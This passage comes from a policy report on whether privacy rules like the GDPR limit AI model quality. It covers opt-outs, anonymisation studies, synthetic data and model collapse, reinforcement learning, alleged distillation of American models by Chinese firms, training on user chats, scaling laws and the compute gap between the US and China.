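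The two projects roughly correspond to the two lawful bases a developer might use for personal data. Apertus uses text unless someone has objected, which is close to relying on legitimate interests with an opt-out. GPT-NL requires agreement, which is closer to consent, though the agreement comes from copyright holders and not from the people the text describes. Honoring opt-outs removes less than a tenth of the text, and the measured loss in performance is small. Requiring opt-in leaves a few hundred billion tokens, while a large training run uses 15 trillion or more. European regulators have accepted legitimate interests for training, so Apertus is a better guide than GPT-NL to what models lose under current law.

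### Models trained only on old books

A book published before 1913 describes almost nobody who is still alive, so the GDPR hardly applies to it, and its copyright has nearly always expired. Several groups have trained models only on such text, mostly to study history or to see how a model responds to events it has never read about. These models contain less personal data than any others.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. In the paper's comparison, TypewriterLM scored 36% on HellaSwag. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model that another team trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, scored 50%. Of the two modern models tested, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, released in 2019 with only 1.5 billion parameters,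 scored 49%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 66%.

Some of that gap comes from style. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in nineteenth-century prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. On the rewritten questions, Qwen3-4B fell to 54%, and Talkie scored 52%. A model can evidently learn a good deal about how everyday life works from old texts alone.

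A model trained only on old books cannot learn about later developments such as antibiotics or Python, and it also has very little text to learn from. Its lower scores therefore reflect both the lack of modern text and the shortage of text overall, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from missing personal data. The shortage is worse in languages other than English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish text from before 1918, and the largest model trained on it has 349 million parameters.

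### Removing the personal data itself

Developers who say they remove personal data usually remove only a few kinds of identifier. The Apertus team used pattern-matching software to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. The Common Pile's cleaning replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Either process would leave in the Porto dentist's name, profession and chess victory. Neither team published a comparison of its model with one trained on the uncleaned text, though a model has little to gain from people's phone numbers.

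*KLUE* (2021), which presents a set of tests for Korean language models, reports a trade-off between removing personal data from pretraining text and model performance. The researchers settled for disguising 16 types of personal detail that pattern-matching could find.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026) comes closest to testing a complete removal of names. It describes pretraining on text in which software had anonymised the names of people, places, organisations and other entities. The researchers estimate that the software caught about 87% of them. They wanted a model that relies on documents supplied by the user instead of memorised facts, and they removed names because most factual statements contain at least one. So they were trying to cause the loss that a frontier developer would want to avoid. Besides the names of private individuals, their method removes names such as Napoleon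 and Toyota, which no privacy law requires. The results can suggest an upper limit on the damage to factual knowledge, but not how much damage would come from removing only private individuals' names.

Medical researchers have tried removing only the details that identify patients, usually when adapting a small existing model to hospital records. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes a method that finds these details, including ones that identify a patient only indirectly, and keeps the model from memorising them. Replacing names with invented ones may do less harm than blanking them out. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, pretrained models on redacted clinical text and on a version with realistic substitutes. Their models beat earlier ones at spotting personal details in records, but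 this narrow task is a weak measure of general ability.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that removing personal details from the worked examples used in post-training reduced a model's general quality only modestly. But the model became much worse at tasks that require using personal details supplied by the user. For example, when editing a letter to a landlord, such a model may replace the landlord's name with a placeholder. A developer could probably avoid this by using invented names in the examples, since the model needs practice handling names but they don't have to be real.

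Small models may also be a poor guide to what frontier models would lose. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) examines the effect of hiding names in questions put to trained models. Stronger models lost the most performance, which suggests that they make more use of names. The paper doesn't measure the effect of training data, but if the same is true in training, removing personal data would reduce performance more as models improve.

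Testing the handicap argument would require training models of several sizes on two versions of a large web crawl, one complete and one without the pages a cautious European lawyer would remove, such as health forums and posts about private people. None of these experiments does this, and no other published experiment appears to. Nobody has published a comparable test of chatbot conversations either. Developers use these conversations in training, and both the GDPR and the PIPL restrict them. They may matter more than scraped pages for learning what users want.

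### Why outsiders can't test frontier models

Most of the tests above ask a model to choose between a few short answers. Frontier developers now compete to build models that can work for hours on a piece of software or a research question, and no study has measured how removing restricted data affects that ability. Fan and colleagues did not test coding, and say their models were too small to test scientific and mathematical reasoning reliably. They measured the effect of opt-outs as of January 2025, so the gap may have widened if many more sites have blocked crawlers since then.

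To repeat the test at the frontier, an outsider would need the training data and enough computing power for two full runs. The Apertus team had up to 4,096 graphics processors, and OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra. A university might manage with less computing power by training small models on a frontier developer's data, with and without some sources, but frontier developers don't release their data.

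Outsiders can't tell from the EU's training-data summaries which sites a European, American or Chinese developer left out, let alone how that affected its models. None of the 39 summaries that AIAL had found by August 2026 named the websites crawled, and only one came from a Chinese developer. AIAL mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google had used a single document for whole families of models.

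Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) suggests that if OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral fully disclosed the websites they train on, the lists would be nearly the same, because each company pretrains on all the public text it can get. If that is right, Europe's rules have not yet deprived Mistral, its best-known developer, of much web text. But the argument rests on a few vague sentences that each company published about its data, and it doesn't cover any Chinese developer.

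Developers could settle much of this question themselves. They already choose training mixtures by training small models on the candidates and comparing them, as the Apertus team did with models of 1.5 billion parameters. A company that claims to need Europeans' posts could compare small models trained with and without them and show the result to the regulator, who has to decide whether the data are necessary.

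## What can replace the missing data

If a European developer leaves the German arthritis forum out of its training set, its model is worse only if nothing else can teach it the same things. Text that owners have licensed or not withheld can replace some of the missing data, as Apertus and the Common Pile showed. Developers also train on text written by models, tasks that a program can mark, the answers of stronger models, and their own users' conversations. Of these, only the conversations consist largely of personal data.

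### Text that models write

Rewritten text is the cheapest kind of synthetic data. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) used a small open model to restate ordinary web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia entry or a series of questions and answers. Models trained on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites learned about three times as fast as those trained on the originals alone. Rewriting removes clutter and repeats the same facts in different forms, which helps a model remember them, but it adds no new facts.

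Rewriting can also rescue pages that developers would otherwise discard as too badly written. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of good web text and rewritten pages. It scored 2.5 points higher, averaged over 22 tests, than a model trained only on good web text. Adding the rewrites also helped more than using twice as much web text. Fan and colleagues lost about 8% of their tokens by obeying robots.txt files. Rewriting could easily make up that volume, though it can't restore a subject that has disappeared from the collection entirely.

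DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation, reports the largest gains. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), it says models trained on its rewritten text reached a given quality up to 7.7 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on this text beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from an older synthetic dataset.

Rewriting still starts with copying an existing page, and if the page contains personal data, a European developer needs a lawful basis to copy it. But less of that data needs to reach the model being trained. For example, a rewriter could turn a newspaper article about a dentist in Porto who won a chess tournament into a description of the winning opening that doesn't mention the dentist.

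A developer can also ask a strong model to write new lessons. The developer gives the model a topic or a short passage and asks for an explanation, an exercise and a worked solution, then repeats this millions of times with different topics and imagined readers. Microsoft built its Phi models this way. Lessons and exercises made up 40% of the pretraining mixture of Phi-4, released in December 2024, and rewritten web pages another 15%. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of this material, yet the much smaller Phi-4 outscored it on graduate-level science questions (56% to 51%) and competition mathematics (80% to 75%).

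On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 answered 3% correctly and GPT-4o 39%. Some of that gap is due to size, since a small model can't store as many facts. But a collection of synthetic lessons also concentrates on what many textbooks have in common, so it is unlikely to cover a minor football club or a local by-election. Synthetic lessons are therefore a good replacement for text that teaches reasoning but a poor one for text that records particular events and people.

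Model-written lessons contain mistakes, so developers filter them, where possible with a checker, a program that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. For a programming exercise, a model writes many solutions, and the developer runs each against a set of tests and keeps those that pass. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry used no human examples. Its software drew random points and lines, deduced everything that followed from them, and worked backwards to find the smallest set of premises for each conclusion. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs. A model trained on them, working with the deduction software, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, and its 2025 successor solved 84% of the olympiad geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. No lawful-basis rule applies to data like these, but most subjects have no equivalent of the deduction software.

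Several developers now disclose that a very large share of their training data is synthetic, among them the K2 Team and Upstage, whose Solar Open is about 23% synthetic. Upstage's case is the closest to Europe's, because the company was short of good Korean text. A Danish or Greek developer could do the same if an existing model writes the language well enough to generate training text. That model will usually have learned the language from scraped web pages, so the method still depends on scraped text, but whoever trained the model collected it and the developer using the model doesn't have to.

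### Whether synthetic data ruins models

The best-known warning about synthetic data is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They took a small language model from Meta, trained it further on Wikipedia articles, and had it write a new dataset of the same size by continuing passages from the old one. They then trained a second model on the new dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

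Rare things disappear first, because a model trained on a limited sample will miss some of them and the next model can't learn what the last one never wrote. A simple case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the "model" is only a bell curve with variance σ², fitted to M measurements. Draw M new measurements from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and continue. With the standard method of fitting, the expected variance after n rounds is

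σ² × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

With 100 measurements a round, the variance falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds. The curve narrows around its middle and the unusual values disappear. In language, these would include minority dialects, obscure subjects and uncommon experiences, such as a rare reaction to an arthritis drug.

Model collapse happens as it did in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment only if each model learns from the unfiltered output of the one before it, over several generations, and each generation discards the original human text. When they instead kept 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

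Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out why in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation either replaces the old data with synthetic data or adds synthetic data to the pile. If it replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first model, so it grows without limit. If it adds to the pile, the error is the first model's error multiplied by

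1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The same pattern appeared in experiments with small language models and image generators, where quality fell when real data was removed and held roughly steady when it was kept.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) challenges this reply by showing, in another simplified setting, that even a very small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The result assumes that synthetic data is simply a worse copy of real data, whereas developers rewrite, select and check theirs. Models such as Phi-4 and Solar Open are a better guide to what happens in practice, and neither collapsed.

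Developers who mix real text with synthetic data need a stock of real text, but not a constant supply of new text. Common Crawl's archive goes back more than a decade, to long before chatbot output became common on the web, and European developers can use it on the same legal footing as before. A privacy rule would do more damage if it removed the only text about a rare subject, because synthetic data is worst at replacing such text.

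### Tasks a program can mark

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the results, but no examples of good answers. When the task is to fix a bug in a program, a set of tests can score the result. Mathematical answers can also be scored automatically if the problem has a known answer or the model writes its proof in a language that a computer can check.

Such a task need not include personal data. A bug in a sorting routine or an equation in three unknowns doesn't identify anyone, so the developer needs no lawful basis to use it. Public code repositories contain programmers' names and email addresses, but the test works just as well without them.

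The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest public demonstration of how much this method can add. It trained V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other checkable problems, without any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature*. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning and correct itself because attempts that did so got more answers right.

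A developer may not even need to collect the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave a model one trivial program, then had it invent small programming puzzles, run the code to find the correct answers, and train on solving them. The model also got better at mathematics, though none of the puzzles were designed to teach it.

Both experiments began with a model already pretrained on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Reinforcement learning brought out and sharpened abilities that pretraining had laid the foundation for, so it can make up for some missing text but can't replace pretraining. It also works best where somebody can write a program that reliably checks the answers. No program can decide whether a letter of condolence is good, or whether a doctor has explained a diagnosis kindly. For such work, developers pay professionals to write tasks and marking schemes,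 and another model applies the schemes. A contract deals with most of the privacy questions, as it does for the people who guide robots, so European developers can hire these professionals as freely as anyone else.

Frontier developers compete over abilities such as completing long programming jobs. Because of reinforcement learning, these abilities depend less on personal data than a chatbot's general knowledge does. A developer with a weaker web crawl but a larger budget for reinforcement learning tasks may well end up with the better model.

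### Copying a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer skip much of this work. The developer sends questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns the method as well as the result. The student also picks up some of what the teacher learned from data the developer never had.

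Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. American companies forbid this in their terms of service, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million.

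The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger and cover seven companies. It gives totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
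| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic says the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, got transcripts indirectly. SenseTime bought them from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to American models, apparently to keep the conversations that passed through it.

Other American accusers followed. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had stolen American technology by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) makes the strongest claim, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

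China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral and common technique, that American companies have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington was applying a double standard to protect its lead (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in fifteen days. AI researchers outside Moonshot objected that the White House had offered no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Fortune (2026) had already mentioned Anthropic's own settlement over pirated books alongside its February accusation.

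Xian's reply answers only part of the charge, because fifteen days would be too short for pretraining but long enough to add a late round of post-training on Fable's answers. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable data for K3, but the Moonshot requests that Anthropic described in September went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different Claude model. The advisory has other weak points. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, although both came out months after R1 and could have helped only with later versions. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt.

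Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But its account is detailed and names particular campaigns and customers, and OpenAI and Google have described similar activity. Large-scale distillation very likely took place, but it is much harder to say how much it helped.

### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The five totals in Anthropic's account add up to about 190 million exchanges. If the average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would come to 380 billion tokens. That is less than 3% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run, but more than the 330 billion tokens of worked examples that the K2 Team used in post-training. Some of the exchanges were not training data, because Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude to help write software and clean data. Distillation on this scale could not have supplied most of a model's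 knowledge, but it could have supplied a large part of its post-training. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee that Chinese AI development is "largely founded" on distillation. He argued that copying would produce the steady gap of about seven months between the best American and Chinese models, and that independent innovation would be unlikely to produce so regular a gap. A lasting shortage of chips or the time it takes for published ideas to spread could also explain the steady gap. Mahmood conceded that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate.

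At the same hearing, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to the original research that Chinese developers publish, much of it about using scarce computing power more efficiently. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from June, similarly argues that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but are not the main source of Chinese progress.

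The effect of distillation probably varies a good deal between companies. Based on Anthropic's February figures, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model. It found that Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly. Interconnect, a different newsletter, expects that cutting off access would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent start-ups. It rates Xiaomi's device data and ByteDance's video as at least as good as Apple's or Google's.

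Even critics who think distillation matters less than Washington believes agree that Chinese companies do it. This weakens the claim that state-directed collection gives China the data it needs. If ministries and state firms could supply good worked examples of programming and reasoning, Alibaba would have had less reason to run thousands of fake accounts to get them from Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) pointed to sources outside the Chinese state, concluding in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models and that American firms are helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

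For language models, the distillation accusations are the best available evidence of what Chinese developers think they are short of, and it isn't scraped personal data. But a company may copy because copying is cheap, even if it could have made the same material itself. It may also be saving computing power more than data, which is why Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) treats distillation mainly as a threat to American chip controls. And state-held data could still matter for robots or face recognition, which a model can't learn from Claude's programming answers.

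European developers can distil too. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows anyone to train other models on its answers. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks that open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers no longer need Claude or GPT. A European company that respects American terms of service may be unable to distil the very best models while a less scrupulous rival does, but that disadvantage comes from contract law, so changing the GDPR would not remove it.

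### Users' conversations

Chatbot conversations are the data source most exposed to lawful-basis law because they contain medical worries, family quarrels and the names of colleagues. They also show what people ask for, how they phrase it, and whether the answer satisfied them. When a user replies that the code still crashes, the developer learns that the answer was wrong without writing a test.

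Records of how users respond to a model can be very useful for training. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described using data on whether users accepted suggestions to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The tool was handling more than 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suggesting edits is a narrow task with unusually clear feedback, and nobody has published a similar comparison for a general chatbot.

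American developers have been widening their access to users' data. OpenAI already trained on consumers' chats unless they opted out. Anthropic had generally not done so, but in August 2025 it asked users of its consumer plans to decide by early October whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. The pop-up shown to existing users had permission switched on by default. Anthropic keeps the data of those who agree for up to five years instead of 30 days. Google said that from September 2025 it would use a sample of the files and photographs people upload to its Gemini app unless they turned a setting off. In April 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began training on what individual subscribers type into its Copilot coding assistant unless they opt out.

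These changes mostly exclude business customers, whose contracts bar the developer from training on their data. A law firm's or a bank's conversations might teach a model more about skilled work than a teenager's homework questions would, but they stay out of training sets in every country for commercial reasons.

In Europe, a developer that wants to train on users' chats can ask for consent or rely on legitimate interests and let people object. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, so a setting that is on by default can serve only as an opt-out. Relying on legitimate interests is harder for chats than for web pages, because a person who tells a chatbot about their depression has not made it public. That rules out the most promising exception to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data. The safest remaining exception is explicit consent, but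 it covers only the person typing, not the sister whose divorce they describe.

As with Meta's public posts, the choice between the two grounds could greatly change the amount of data available. In a 2025 survey commissioned by the privacy group noyb, only 7% of Meta's users in Germany wanted the company to train AI on their data. noyb campaigns against such training, and people don't always act as their survey answers suggest, but the figure gives an idea of how much data might remain under strict consent. Mistral, which has to comply with the GDPR at home, and OpenAI both use an opt-out for non-business users.

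For a company with a worldwide service, even the strict version would leave plenty of data. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and academic economists, reports that users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. At 100 tokens a message, which is another guess, that is 250 billion tokens a day. If 7% of users everywhere agreed to training, their messages would match the K2 Team's 330 billion tokens of worked examples in under three weeks. Most of the messages would be repetitive, but a developer needs only a varied sample.

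The loss would be greater for small languages and small companies. Nearly everyone who chats in Danish or Finnish lives in a country that applies the GDPR, so OpenAI can't replace missing Danish conversations with American ones. A start-up with 50,000 users would have 3,500 left under the 7% figure, too few to learn much from. An opt-out avoids most of this loss in both cases, so the damage depends on whether regulators and courts continue to accept opt-outs for private chats. They have settled this question more fully for public posts.

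The PIPL requires consent for training on what people type, so Chinese developers don't have an easier rule to follow, but they may not follow it in practice. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. It says DeepSeek and Moonshot sometimes gave Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using a Chinese model. The conversations included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, writing in at least a dozen languages. If the account is right, the companies probably broke Chinese law by passing on personal information without separate consent. It would also be the clearest known case of Chinese developers gaining training data by ignoring a privacy rule that European developers have to obey.

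Developers can replace some of the missing conversations with ones that users agree to share or that models generate. In 2024 researchers at Cornell University and the Allen Institute for AI released *WildChat*, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They gave people free access to the chatbot in return for explicit permission to collect and publish what they wrote. Developers also have one model play the user and another the assistant, as the K2 Team does. A simulated user can ask for a refund or complain about a crash, but it can imitate only the kinds of people described in its training data, and it can't reveal a need that no developer has thought of.

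## Whether data or computing power limits frontier models

Most substitutes for missing text require computing power. A model has to generate the synthetic text, and in reinforcement learning it may attempt the same programming task thousands of times before it improves. A developer with plenty of processors can therefore make up for some missing text, while one with too few may be unable to use all the text it already has. Researchers have a rough formula for this trade-off.

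### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of text it trains on. To find one, researchers train many small models and fit a curve to the results. The best-known example comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives it as

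loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a sentence. A/N^α is the penalty for a model that is too small, and B/D^β is the penalty for too little text. Both penalties shrink more and more slowly as N and D grow.

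Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the data penalty as 410.7/D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. With 15 trillion tokens, the penalty is about 0.084. Losing 8% of those tokens, roughly the share that Fan and colleagues lost by obeying robots.txt, would raise it by about 0.002. Losing half would raise it by about 0.018.

The formula also gives a way to compare lost data with lost compute, because the compute for a pretraining run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens (N × D). Suppose a developer planned to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens but has only a seventh of the compute needed, which is roughly the ratio of China's total compute to America's. It could cut both the parameter count and the token count by a factor of about 2.6.

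| Change | Rise in loss | Probability given to a correct token that had 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 8% of the tokens | 0.002 | 19.96% |
| Lose half of the tokens | 0.018 | 19.6% |
| Have a seventh of the compute | 0.059 | 18.9% |

On these figures, the shortage of compute does about thirty times as much harm as losing 8% of the text. The developer could fully offset the lost text by making the model about 7% larger. Training would use no more compute than before, because there would be fewer tokens to process, but the finished model would cost slightly more to run.

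These numbers extrapolate an old formula well beyond the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had up to about 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is thirty times their largest token count. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the curve and got a β of about 0.37, which would roughly halve the two data losses in the table. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) defends the main practical lesson, that developers should increase model size and token count together.

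This is why developers with more compute want more data. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a developer that gets ten times the compute should use about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens. Many developers train small models on far more text than this rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Still, the developers with the most compute should be the first to run short of text.

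### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest weakness is that it counts every token the same. It predicts the same loss whether the 8% of tokens a developer removes come from advertising spam or medical websites. Yet Fan and colleagues' models lost more on medical questions than on average. Selecting data can also improve a model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, kept only about 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb to make FineWeb-Edu, and small models trained on the selection did better on tests of knowledge.

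Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that it can be a poor guide to performance on particular tasks. Removing every post about a rare reaction to an arthritis drug from a model's training data would hardly change its average loss.

The formula overstates the harm in another respect, because it assumes a developer uses each token only once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on new text, though the benefit fades with further repetition. A developer that lost half of its text could therefore train on the other half twice and probably lose much less than 0.018.

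### How much public text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when developers will have used up public text. Several of the researchers worked at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. The first version projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. By the 2024 revision, it had become clear that well-filtered web pages could train models as well as books and papers, and the paper estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing as they had been, developers would reach the limit between 2026 and 2032.

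Reported training sets have since grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At the earlier growth rate, more than doubling every year, that figure would have reached nearly 90 trillion by 2026. Instead, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, and DeepSeek reported 33 trillion for its largest V4 model in 2026. The undisclosed American totals may be far higher.

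The staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission say that frontier developers have largely exhausted the open web. That could be true even though 36 trillion tokens is only about an eighth of the forecast's 300 trillion. The forecast's total allows for training on good text several times, so the amount of distinct text is smaller, and developers reject much of what they crawl. They may have copied nearly everything worth having and still train on a few tens of trillions of tokens. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said similarly at a conference in December 2024 that data was not growing because "we have but one internet".

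If this is right, the growth of training sets will slow gradually as text runs out, and developers will spend more of their compute on synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This may already have begun.

### Whether running out makes privacy rules matter more

While good text is plentiful, a developer that drops a source, such as a German arthritis forum, can replace it with other pages. Once the developer is already using all the good public text, it can't replace a dropped source, and in that sense lawful-basis rules matter more.

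The formula suggests that the effect on overall quality would still be small. For a developer training on 300 trillion tokens, removing 8% of them would raise the model's loss by about 0.0009, less than half the increase at 15 trillion, because each extra token lowers the loss by less when there are already so many.

The rules would probably have more effect when developers move on from public text to private messages, closed social networks, emails and chatbot conversations, which contain far more personal data than the average web page. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that such text would postpone the shortage by much, because using it would violate people's privacy and invite legal challenges, much of it is low quality, and rival companies own different parts of it.

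Even if China's government ordered Tencent to share its users' messages, Chinese developers would have less compute than American developers to train on them. The formula suggests that a developer with seven times the compute needs about three times as many tokens. The data shortage should therefore affect American developers first, and the United States has no federal lawful-basis rule.

### How much compute each country has

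Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The rest of the world, including all of Europe, got the remaining 18%. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang also puts America's compute at about seven times China's.

The difference is larger still between the biggest sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They concluded that the site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing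 power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used for such comparisons. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Cottier and Bye think that only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity.

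The estimate depends partly on how powerful Huawei's chips are. Cottier and Bye use Huawei's own disclosures to rate the main one, the Ascend 910C, at 76% of an H100. DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That figure would lower the estimate of Horinger's computing power by about a fifth.

Huawei can't easily make up the difference with more chips, because American export controls restrict its access to memory and manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. China has also relied on smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

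American export policy could narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain an amount of AI compute that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Chinese companies can still train large models despite export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips for one large run even if the country is short of them, but it then has fewer left for experiments, synthetic data and serving customers. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made processors, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Li's *China or US, who has the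 ticket to the finals* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made processors in Zhengzhou and argues that a shortage of electricity may hold America back.

### What Chinese developers say holds them back

Chinese developers complain about chips more than about data. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". David Feith of the Hudson Institute writes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint.

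The most useful statement is in DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model. DeepSeek concedes that the model knows less about the world than the best closed models and says it will close the gap with more pretraining compute. It attributes the gap to less training compute, even though missing web text would be an obvious explanation.

eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States because of the compute gap. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a 20% or lower chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American developers within three to five years. He said American companies could devote large amounts of compute to research, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's.

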